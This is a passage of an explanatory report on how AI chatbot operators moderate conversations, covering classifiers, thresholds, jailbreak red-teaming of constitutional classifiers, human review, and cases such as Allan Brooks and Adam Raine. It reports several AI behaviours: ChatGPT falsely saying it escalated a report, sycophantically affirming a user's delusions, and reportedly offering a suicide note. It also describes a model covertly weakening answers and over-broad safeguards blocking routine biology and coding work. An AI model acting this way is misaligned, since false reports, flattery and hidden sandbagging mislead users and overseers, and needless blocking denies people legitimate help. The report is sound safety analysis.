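Where real examples were too scarce even for this, the team used GPT-3 to write artificial ones. Artificial examples also helped to correct mistakes. An early version of the classifier confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. "All immigrants" appeared in 21 training examples, 17 of them hateful, and the classifier had apparently learned to treat the phrase as evidence of hate. The team then trained it on pairs of sentences that made the same insulting remark about an ethnic group and about an object, such as a black blanket. To label both correctly, the classifier had to consider the insult and its target together. Adding 69,000 examples of this kind raised its score for detecting hateful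 content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

### Setting a threshold

OpenAI's current moderation service checks text and images against 13 categories, including advice on committing crimes, which was not a category in 2022. For each category, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no flag. OpenAI tells businesses to use the scores as signals for their own policies, not as automatic decisions to block. One reason for caution is that a model's refusal can be flagged just for mentioning the harmful thing it won't help with.

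A classifier flags a conversation that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, but it also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags by mistake. A tutorial from OpenAI recommends choosing a threshold by assembling test messages with known answers and counting the correct flags, false flags, correct passes and misses at each setting. The right balance depends on the product, so a creative writing site might accept a higher threshold for violence than a homework helper would. In the tutorial's examples, a message from a user who would "kill for a cup" of coffee passes the check, while a model's detailed description of a scene from a violent film does not.

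OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, so a score of 0.8 may not mean the same thing next year. The company warns that businesses relying on particular scores may need to recalibrate their thresholds.

### When the harm is rare

Recall and the false positive rate don't tell an operator how many flags will be correct. That share is called precision, and it also depends on the base rate, which is how common the harm is in the first place:

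precision = (recall × base rate) / [recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)].

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, is planning violence. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate flags 1,080 of these people, but it also flags about 1.2 million others. Only about one in 1,100 flags is correct. If a human reviewer can handle 500 cases a week, which allows less than five minutes for each, the operator needs about 2,400 reviewers.

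A second automated stage can reduce the load. Suppose it examines only the flagged users, passes on 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the harmless ones, and errs independently of the first stage.

| Each week | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users flagged | 1,080 | 972 |
| Harmless users flagged | about 1,200,000 | about 12,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.09% | 7.5% |
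| Reviewers needed | about 2,400 | 26 |
| Dangerous users missed | 120 | 228 |

The operator now needs 26 reviewers for about 13,000 flags, but it misses 108 dangerous users it would have caught before. Over nine in ten of the remaining flags are false, so an operator that automatically banned or reported everyone flagged would mostly punish innocent people.

The example makes a strong assumption that the two stages' errors are independent. Both stages might well wrongly flag a novelist's realistic murder plot for the same reason. If the second stage still flagged 10% of the harmless users instead of 1%, about 120,000 of them would remain and the operator would need around 240 reviewers. The example also assumes that nearly everyone planning violence reveals it to the chatbot, which is optimistic.

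Precision improves quickly when the harm is more common. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reported OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that base rate, about 39% of the hypothetical one-stage classifier's flags would be correct. But it would produce nearly two million flags a week, so the operator would still have many to review despite the better precision.

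### Models that read the policy

A traditional classifier learns from examples that people labelled under the written policy, not from the policy itself. It has to infer the rule from what the harmful examples have in common. An operator that changes the rule has to retrain the classifier, often after collecting new examples.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented a pair of open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of content, write out their reasoning, and then give a verdict. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and apply it without training a model. OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts. OpenAI often starts with strict policies when it releases a new model and adjusts them as it learns more about the real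 risks.

In some launches, this reasoning took up as much as 16% of the total computing power, so OpenAI uses two stages. In areas such as biology and self-harm, a small, fast classifier with high recall first picks out content related to the subject, and Safety Reasoner examines only that. Sometimes Safety Reasoner runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait, and OpenAI intervenes afterwards if necessary.

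These models still make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a model applied several policies to each item and scored only if it was right on all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored on 46.3% of items and Safety Reasoner on 52.2%. This is a strict test, because a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with unrelated errors, would get all seven right only 48% of the time. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can do better than these models, and may be preferable for complex risks.

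It is also unclear how closely such models follow the policy they are given. In *LPG* (2026), researchers took messages that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe." DynaGuard-8B, a purpose-built moderation model, changed its verdict in only 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general-purpose model, did so in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard had apparently learned a fixed standard of harm and often applied it regardless of the policy. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading language models and five moderation models that accept custom policies, and judged them "far from reliable." They had particular trouble when one rule depended on another or when the policy defined an unfamiliar concept. Checking each rule separately helped, but it takes more computation.

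### Checks that run during an answer

Chatbots usually show their answers as they write them. When a business checks such answers with OpenAI's moderation service, the scores arrive only once the whole answer is finished, and the user may already have read it. The business can hold the answer back until the scores arrive, but the user then has to wait longer. For images and video, OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check the output in steps and block unsafe results as they form.

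Anthropic built a system that can stop a written answer partway through (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The researchers started with a "constitution," a list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model wrote questions and answers across all these categories. The researchers then used software to translate and paraphrase the examples and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. To reduce false alarms, they added harmless queries collected from contractors.

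The researchers used this material to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer and estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the system stops the answer. The researchers chose the combination of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives below fixed limits on several sets of ordinary requests.

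The first major test used a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, in this case all ten questions. But the prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it too restrictive to release. One apparent success came from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly triggered.

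A later version, focused on chemical weapons, was much more practical. It blocked over 95% of a set of automatically generated jailbreak attempts, while Claude blocked 14% without the classifiers. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and the computation required rose by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant in the sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system. It held for five days, but by the end of the week one of the 339 participants had found a universal jailbreak. The participants had some advantages over real attackers, since they got immediate automated feedback on whether an answer was detailed enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

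*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced the successor in January 2026. The paper found that the old system was vulnerable because it checked prompts and answers separately, and an answer written in disguised terms can seem harmless when read without the request. The new system uses a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt. Testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, though this comparison rests on just 13 cases for the old design and 2 for the new one. The change also made the safeguard 50% more expensive to run.

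To bring the cost down, the researchers added a probe, which reads the main model's internal activity much as Zhang and colleagues' simple classifier did. At each token, it calculates

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is a list of numbers describing the model's internal state, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability. The main model has already computed a, so the probe needs very little extra work. For one open model, the researchers estimated about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A single odd token can produce a spuriously high score, so the system averages scores over neighboring tokens.

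In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The final decision combines both scores. The system scored a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in the background and would have refused 0.05% of it. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attack attempts and found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The system used about a fortieth of the computation that the single classifier did. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

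The 87% drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares figures from different tests. In the paper's own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the improvement is closer to a third. The system's clean record against universal jailbreaks excludes those that experts outside the reward program found for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

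The results offer some support for the independence assumed in the invented example. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the separate classifier were less closely related than those of two separate classifiers, and combining a probe with a classifier blocked more attacks than using either alone. This makes sense because the probe uses the model's internal state while the classifier reads the text. However, their errors were only partly independent, and both had learned from the same kind of data.

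Checks that run while a model is answering have to be fast, so Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers afterwards to look for jailbreaks and attempted jailbreaks. These can't prevent the first harmful answer, but they can help the company notice an attack that the faster checks missed.

### Harms that nobody was looking for

Every system described so far looks for kinds of harm that somebody has chosen. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not see how widespread such conversations were. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress.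 The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

OpenAI had been able to detect writing about self-harm since at least 2022, when self-harm was one of the five main categories in Markov and colleagues' classifier. But building a classifier for a harm evidently doesn't mean that anyone will use it to look for users in trouble. The classifier had no category for delusion, though Adler's analysis of the Brooks transcripts showed that software could recognize some conversations involving delusion once someone ran it.

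When OpenAI looked for signs of possible psychosis or mania after releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, it estimated that 0.07% of users showed them, or about 560,000 people at the time. Another 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Possible psychosis or mania was 700 times as common as planned violence in the invented example. The estimate doesn't establish how many people were affected in the spring, when a different model was in use, or whether ChatGPT had caused their symptoms.

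OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm. The moderation service it offers other businesses still has no category for delusion or mania, so a company that relies on it alone could miss another case like Brooks's. Once it recognized the problem, such a company could write its own policy and give it to a model such as gpt-oss-safeguard, which would be quicker than collecting thousands of training examples.

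### Harmless speech that gets flagged

Operators sometimes flag harmless requests on purpose. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers will then probably unlock something in the margin and nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later trained a new classifier to stop a technique that Amazon researchers had reported, which blocked the technique over 99% of the time but also interrupted more routine coding.

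The biology safeguards were broader still. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, they blocked almost all biology questions, so someone asking about a lab result could get an answer from a less capable model. Anthropic judged this better than delaying the release by weeks or months. It then rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from outside experts, described the harmless uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model by about 85%, so by the company's later standard, most of the original interruptions had been unnecessary. Professional researchers benefited less, because Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

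The early restrictions annoyed even people who did not object to safety measures in general. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called them "a little too trigger-happy." *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes his remark but mainly concerns a more troubling practice. When Fable 5 detected requests related to developing advanced AI, it gave weaker answers without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry, it apologized and said it would make the restriction visible. Users can complain about a visible false positive or go elsewhere, but someone who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may rely on it, and the operator won't hear about the mistake.

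False positives also affect some people more than others. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier could give text a higher hate score if it contained the word "gay," and a higher sexual content score if it contained "her." Training on balanced artificial examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The likely cause is that abusive writing often names the groups it attacks, so a classifier learns to associate those names with abuse. People in those groups have the most reason to discuss the abuse, so their conversations are especially likely to be flagged.

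### Less-used languages

Only about 5% of the training examples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were in languages other than English, and the team had not rigorously tested it in those languages. The choice was understandable because most of OpenAI's traffic was in English at the time, but the company had little idea how well the classifier worked in other languages.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) notes that safeguards have often performed worse outside English in multilingual tests, and cites evidence that safety training helps more in languages with plenty of written material. It also suggests that some failures occur only with a particular request in a particular language. If so, a good average score for a language could hide serious gaps.

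Policy-reading models may have the same difficulty. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba on a general knowledge test. OpenAI cautions that this test doesn't directly measure moderation, but a model that understands Yoruba less well will probably be worse at distinguishing a threat from a joke in Yoruba.

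Collecting good examples in every language would be very expensive. *CREST* (2025) proposes grouping 100 languages by similarity, translating existing examples into 13 widely used ones, and training a classifier on the translations in the hope that it will also work for the rest. This is much cheaper, but translated examples may not contain the slurs, euphemisms and coded threats that speakers of a language use. An operator that tests mainly with translated messages could overlook this gap when it measures recall.

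## How people review flagged conversations

A flag shows that a message resembles something the operator wants to find, but not what the writer intends to do. A human reviewer has to work that out and choose how the operator should respond.

### What a reviewer adds to a score

Suppose a user asks when a former manager leaves his office, and a classifier scores the message 0.85 for threatened violence. A reviewer who reads the account's history might find that the user has spent two months drafting a crime novel in which the victim has the manager's name. The reviewer would probably then dismiss the case despite the score. Or the reviewer might find questions from earlier that week about trains to the manager's town and the penalties for assault. Neither question would be flagged by itself, but alongside the latest message they look like preparation.

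A fictional setting doesn't prove that a request is harmless, because people can disguise a real plan as a story. A reviewer can consider whether the details serve the story. For example, a thriller needs a believable crime but rarely needs a living person's actual working hours.

Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue in *JMIR Mental Health* that the mental health risks of using chatbots develop over time. A user who mentions feeling low in January and is giving away belongings in March may never write a single message that scores as high risk. Software can track this change across an account, but a person still has to decide whether the user is in crisis or moving house.

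Reviewers have less information than a therapist or a police officer would. They can read what the user typed, but they can't hear the user's tone of voice or ask questions during the conversation.

### OpenAI's procedure

The review procedure OpenAI published in April 2026 begins with a flag, usually from an automated system. People can also report a chat that someone has shared with them, and both software and trained staff examine these reports.

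Reviewers are trained on OpenAI's policies and work in secure systems with limited access to user information, under confidentiality rules. They have to judge whether the user has broken OpenAI's rules and whether the user might commit violence. The two answers can differ, since one person may break the rules by writing threats as a joke, while another may describe a planned attack without asking ChatGPT for help.

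A reviewer can dismiss a case, ban the user, or send the case for a deeper investigation if there are signs of serious real-world harm. Staff then assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI reserves this stage for a small share of cases, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.

OpenAI deliberately keeps its criteria for contacting the police flexible. It points out that a user who poses a real and imminent danger may never mention the target, means and timing of an attack in ChatGPT. A rule that required all three would be easy to apply consistently, but it would miss such people. A flexible rule can catch them, but it leaves more to the individual reviewer's judgement.

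If a banned user appeals, OpenAI reviews the decision "to confirm the outcome." Its description leaves out whether a different person handles the appeal, how long the review takes and how often appeals succeed. It also omits how many cases reviewers read and how long they spend on each. The procedure sounds sensible, but an outsider can't tell how well it works.

### Who reads conversations at other companies

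The contractors in Cox's report read conversations to improve OpenAI's models, not to moderate users, and Anthropic confirmed to him that it also uses human review to improve its models. Anthropic's 2025 privacy guidance described narrower access for moderation. Staff could not read conversations by default, but could if a user submitted feedback or the company needed to enforce its usage policy.

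In its 2025 privacy notice for Gemini, Google warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Google stored reviewed chats separately from the user's account and could keep them for up to three years, even if the user deleted them. Meta's terms for its AI products allowed it to review conversations automatically or manually.

At all four companies, a person may read a conversation that the user considered private. The policies describe what staff and contractors are allowed to read, but not how much they do read or whether anyone will read a conversation in which the user is in danger.

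### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. According to the AI Incident Database's summary of his parents' legal complaint, by late fall he was asking the chatbot whether he had a mental illness. In the following months he repeatedly discussed suicide with it, in increasing detail. He died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

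The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of which scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* also reports the total of 377. The complaint further alleges that flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, and that OpenAI never intervened.

Many people write about self-harm without being in immediate danger, so even a score above 90% might have an innocent explanation. The alleged increase is harder to explain that way. A reviewer who saw the flags together would have had good reason to read the conversations, even without being sure about any single message.

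OpenAI disputes the family's account. PolitiFact reports that the company said the quoted chats were selective and needed more context, and gave the court full transcripts under seal. OpenAI said in a filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. A lawyer for the family replied that ChatGPT had also offered to write a suicide note and had encouraged Adam on the night he died. The case was still unresolved in December 2025, and outsiders could not check either account against the sealed transcripts.

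OpenAI's defence and the allegation about the flags can both be true. If ChatGPT suggested help more than 100 times, the model was repeatedly responding to signs of danger. Neither figure shows that a person at OpenAI read the conversations.

OpenAI may not have had anyone assigned to review conversations flagged for self-harm. In a post on the day of the lawsuit, the company described human review for users planning to harm others, but for suicidal users it described training the model to recommend a hotline or professional help. This fits Hill and Valentino-DeVries's finding that the company's investigators were not yet looking for self-harm that spring.

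Relying on the model was risky because chatbots were least consistent on the questions that most depended on context. A study of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which appeared on the same day as the lawsuit, found that they generally avoided answering the most dangerous questions about suicide but were inconsistent on less extreme questions that could still lead to harm (Associated Press report in Fortune, 2025).

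OpenAI has since given human reviewers a role in some of these cases. Under the April 2026 procedure, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive an alert if the automated system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The alerts protect only teenagers with linked accounts, and they depend on a reviewer reading the case in time.

### Allan Brooks

Over three weeks in May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old Canadian, that he had discovered a form of mathematics powerful enough to take down the internet. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reported that the exchange lasted more than 300 hours and that Brooks stopped believing this with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

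With Brooks's permission, Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, analyzed the transcripts, which contain more than a million words. He also ran them through classifiers that OpenAI had helped develop to study users' emotional well-being. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed unwavering agreement with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique (Zeff, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*).

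Adler's results show that OpenAI had tools that could detect the behavior. Because Adler ran these classifiers months after the conversation, the results don't show that OpenAI received live warnings and ignored them. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop."

The figures also don't prove that an alarm would have singled out Brooks, because the model was known for flattery and might have scored highly in many harmless conversations. To find the dangerous ones, OpenAI would have needed to combine the scores with other evidence, such as a conversation's length and increasingly strange subject matter, and then have someone read the conversation.

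Brooks tried to get someone to read the conversation, and ChatGPT falsely claimed to have escalated it. The claim was so convincing that Adler wondered whether OpenAI had added the feature since he left the company. Such a claim can do harm, because a user who believes that staff are already investigating has less reason to seek help elsewhere. Adler describes another distressed man who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives and who was later shot dead by police.

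Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, describing the psychological harm and offering full transcripts. The first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him and manage its stored memories. When he asked for his report to go to the safety or legal team, he received general advice about chatbots making mistakes. He tried again with more detail and excerpts from the conversation, but again the reply did not address them.

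Adler acknowledges that OpenAI receives an enormous number of support requests and that many support staff aren't equipped to deal with a person in crisis. He recommends staffing the support team appropriately and giving ChatGPT an accurate, regularly tested description of its abilities. OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved the chatbot's responses to people in distress.

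A better support team would have helped Brooks, but OpenAI's review procedure might still have missed him. Reviewers check whether a user has broken the rules or might become violent, and the transcripts make Brooks look like a victim of the product. A reviewer who applied those criteria literally could dismiss a conversation like his as harmless. To catch it, the operator would also have to check how its model was affecting the user.

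### When reviewers can't keep up

Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that has to search millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up with the disturbing content. One member, whom the article calls Sarah, used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people a week. Reviewing their conversations would take 2,700 reviewers handling 500 cases each, so a tiny team could read only a small fraction of them.

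Even a slight shortage of reviewers causes growing delays. If a hypothetical team receives 13,000 cases a week and can handle 12,000, its backlog grows by 1,000 cases every week. After ten weeks it has 10,000 unread cases, and a new case waits almost six days if the team works through them in order. That wait may be acceptable for a fraud investigation, but a review that late is useless for someone who may be suicidal tonight.

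The team could read the highest-scoring cases first, which would shorten the wait for the most obvious emergencies. But a gradual decline of the kind that concerns Morrin and colleagues may never produce a high score, so it could stay at the bottom of the queue indefinitely. Raising the threshold for a flag would shrink the backlog, but the team's statistics would then omit the dangerous cases that fell below the threshold.

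### When reviewers disagree

Two careful people can read the same conversation and reach different conclusions. The Decoder reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees discussed whether to alert the police about a user who later became the suspect in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada. Most cases get less attention, and the outcome may depend on who is working that day.

An operator can measure consistency by giving two reviewers the same cases, but the percentage on which they agree is misleading when few cases are dangerous. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 flagged conversations and each call 50 of them dangerous. They agree on 930 conversations, or 93%, but only 15 of those are ones they both call dangerous. Of the 50 conversations the first reviewer calls dangerous, the second agrees on just 30%.

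Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Two people who each picked 5% of cases at random would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

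Reviewers can disagree because they are careless, but also because the policy is vague. In early 2022, a worker in Kenya who was labelling text for OpenAI read an explicit superhero story that began with a rape but later became ambiguous about consent. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether to label it as sexual violence. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, found no answer in the document that recorded her question. Without an answer, the next labeller to read a similar story would have had to guess.

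Deeper investigations and second readings can reduce inconsistency, but they take time from the same overstretched staff. It makes sense to reserve them for decisions with serious consequences, such as permanent bans and police reports, and for cases the first reviewer finds difficult.

Reviewers can also agree with each other merely because they trust an automated score more than their own reading, a tendency known as automation bias. A reviewer who sees a score of 0.97 before reading a conversation may notice every hostile sentence but overlook signs that it is fiction. If nine out of ten flags are false, reviewers can instead get into the habit of dismissing them, and may give the real one the same few seconds as the others.

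An operator can hide the score until the reviewer has recorded a first opinion. It can also mix in cases with known answers, including dangerous conversations with low scores and harmless ones with high scores. If reviewers mostly follow the scores in these cases, they aren't adding much judgement.

### What the work does to people

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, an outsourcing company whose workers in Kenya labelled them. Some passages described child sexual abuse, torture and suicide in graphic detail. OpenAI used the labels in a detection tool that it later built into ChatGPT.

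Perrigo interviewed four of the roughly three dozen workers and examined their payslips. They took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. Sama told him that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that its fee also covered buildings, benefits and supervisors.

Three of the workers said they had to read and label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. That leaves two to four minutes for each, and some passages were well over 1,000 words. Sama put the number at 70 passages, which would allow almost eight minutes each. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets.

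All four workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a description of sexual abuse in front of a child. They said counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful because of pressure to work faster. Sama said individual and group sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time, and OpenAI said it had understood that workers could decline any task without penalty. The interviews cover a small part of the workforce, but payslips and internal documents support the account of low pay.

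Sama ended the contracts eight months early, after a dispute over a separate project to collect images, some of which were illegal. Workers said their managers also blamed the decision on bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook. Most workers moved to other projects without the bonus of about $70 a month for explicit content, and some lost their jobs. One worker told Perrigo that the job had been "a way to provide for our families."

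Later reports suggest that these problems weren't confined to one contractor. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes an investigation into the thousands of people who rate and moderate the output of Google's AI products through the contractor GlobalLogic. One worker had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. She said the pressure had led to panic attacks and that her employer had provided no mental health support.

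Futurism's *Grok's Populi* reports that 12 current and former workers at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told Business Insider they regularly encountered sexually explicit content, including AI-generated depictions of child sexual abuse. Because these workers chose to talk to reporters, their accounts can't show how common such experiences are across the industry.

The Kenyan workers labelled training examples, Google's contractors rated a model's output, and neither group necessarily decided what should happen to a user. But moderation reviewers read similar material, with the added burden of knowing that a real person may be in danger. Sarah's team apparently read some of these conversations after it was too late to help.

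Poor conditions also make review less reliable. A tired or distressed reader with two minutes for a long passage is more likely to miss a sentence that changes its meaning. Regular rotation, independent counselling and limits on daily exposure to distressing material therefore protect users as well as staff. With these measures, the operator needs more reviewers for the same number of cases.

### The privacy of reviewed conversations

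Many people tell a chatbot things they haven't told anyone else. In Cox's investigation, someone who works with the prompts doubted that users imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations. OpenAI tries to remove personal information before those contractors see a chat, but it acknowledges that sensitive details can get through.

European law requires companies to be open about human review. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) notes a 2025 ruling by the European Union's highest court that the company collecting people's data must inform them. By that reasoning, OpenAI, not its contractors, must tell ChatGPT users about human readers. A sentence in a long privacy policy may be enough legally, but it may not change what most users expect.

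Moderation intrudes on users' privacy more than the contractors' work does. Reviewers need the surrounding conversations to tell a novelist from an attacker, and the operator must be able to identify the account in case it needs to ban or help the user. Removing names and personal details would make the review more private but less useful. Most of the people whose conversations are read will have done nothing wrong. In the earlier two-stage example, reviewers read the conversations of about 12 harmless users for each dangerous user.

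Another objection is that review may discourage people from seeking help. Someone with suicidal thoughts might stop writing about them after learning that a stranger could be reading. The chatbot could not then suggest a hotline, and the operator would have nothing to flag. It is difficult to measure how often this happens, because people who keep quiet leave no record.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that the law should give conversations with an AI the same kind of privacy as those with a therapist (Smith, 2025). He was concerned that a court could force OpenAI to hand over a user's most sensitive chats. The comparison is compatible with some review, since therapists in many places may break confidentiality when someone's life is at risk. But patients choose their therapists, who know them, while a reviewer is an unknown employee responding to a score.

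Companies can partly protect users' privacy by restricting access to flagged conversations, as OpenAI says it does. Fewer readers, secure systems and confidentiality rules make leaks and idle browsing less likely. But somebody still reads the conversation, and a small, closely restricted team is more likely to fall behind on reviews.

Software can also do more of the reading. On its alignment research blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that examine millions of conversations for failures by its models. The judges sometimes find problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. Their reports quote conversations as evidence, so people who read the reports may still see private text.

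Anthropic's Clio, introduced in December 2024, gives staff less to read. Claude first extracts general features of each conversation, such as its topic. Software then groups similar conversations, and Claude writes a summary of each group that is meant to leave out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small, so that an unusual conversation can't identify the person who wrote it.

This works well for learning that many accounts are producing similar spam, but not for finding one person planning an attack, because the rule that protects unusual conversations also hides the rare ones that most need attention. If a group looks suspicious, someone has to read the conversations behind the summary to find out who is responsible and what they intended.

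Summaries of individual conversations would preserve more of the context, but they can contain mistakes. OpenAI evaluated short safety summaries that give ChatGPT context from a user's earlier conversations. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. That may be good enough to help a chatbot respond more carefully, but a reviewer would still need to check the original messages before banning someone or contacting their family.

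The strongest protection is to keep no record, and some business customers have agreements under which the operator doesn't store prompts or replies after processing them. Automated checks can still run during processing and may block a request. But the operator's reviewers can't later read the surrounding conversation, compare it with last month's or reconsider a mistaken flag on appeal. Responsibility for that review falls on the business, if it has kept its own records and has someone to read them.

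## Bans, alerts to families and reports to police

A reviewer who finds a conversation worrying can rarely be sure that anyone is in danger. Operators therefore have several possible responses, from issuing a warning to notifying the police. They need more evidence for responses that could do more harm if mistaken.

### The range of responses

A warning needs the least evidence. One message that seems to break a rule is enough, because a mistaken warning takes only a moment of an innocent user's time. A warning may stop someone who was careless or curious, but a user with a real plan learns from it that the operator is watching and may word later messages more carefully.

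The operator can also make the model more cautious. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would share less information that could be misused when a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat if someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. These steps are automatic, so they can work even when reviewers are days behind. But OpenAI has not defined the warning signs, and they may well appear in harmless chats, such as a crime novelist's.

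Some of the new limits apply whether or not a user shows violent intent. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and give teenagers less practical information about weapons.

A ban requires a reviewer to find that the user broke a rule, but not that the user is dangerous. It is the most an operator can do without involving anybody else, and it immediately ends the model's help to that account. However, the user can open another account or go to a competitor, and the operator then knows less about a person it had reason to worry about.

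A relative or friend who receives an alert can help in ways the operator can't, such as by staying with the user overnight or locking away medicines. Alerts can be sent even if the user hasn't broken any rules. When OpenAI alerts parents to a teenager's distress, it tells them only what they need to keep the teenager safe, and they can't read the chats. In July 2026 it also began telling parents with linked accounts when it had closed a teenager's account for violence. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) also reported plans for alerts about eating disorders. For adults, OpenAI announced in April 2026 that users would soon be able to name a trusted contact to receive such notices. An alert reaches nobody if the user has linked no account and named no contact. It can also make things worse if the parent is the cause of the distress.

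OpenAI refers a user to the police only when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Police can question someone, detain them or take away their guns, none of which an operator can do. If a referral is mistaken, they may do these things to someone who was never going to hurt anyone.

### Tumbler Ridge

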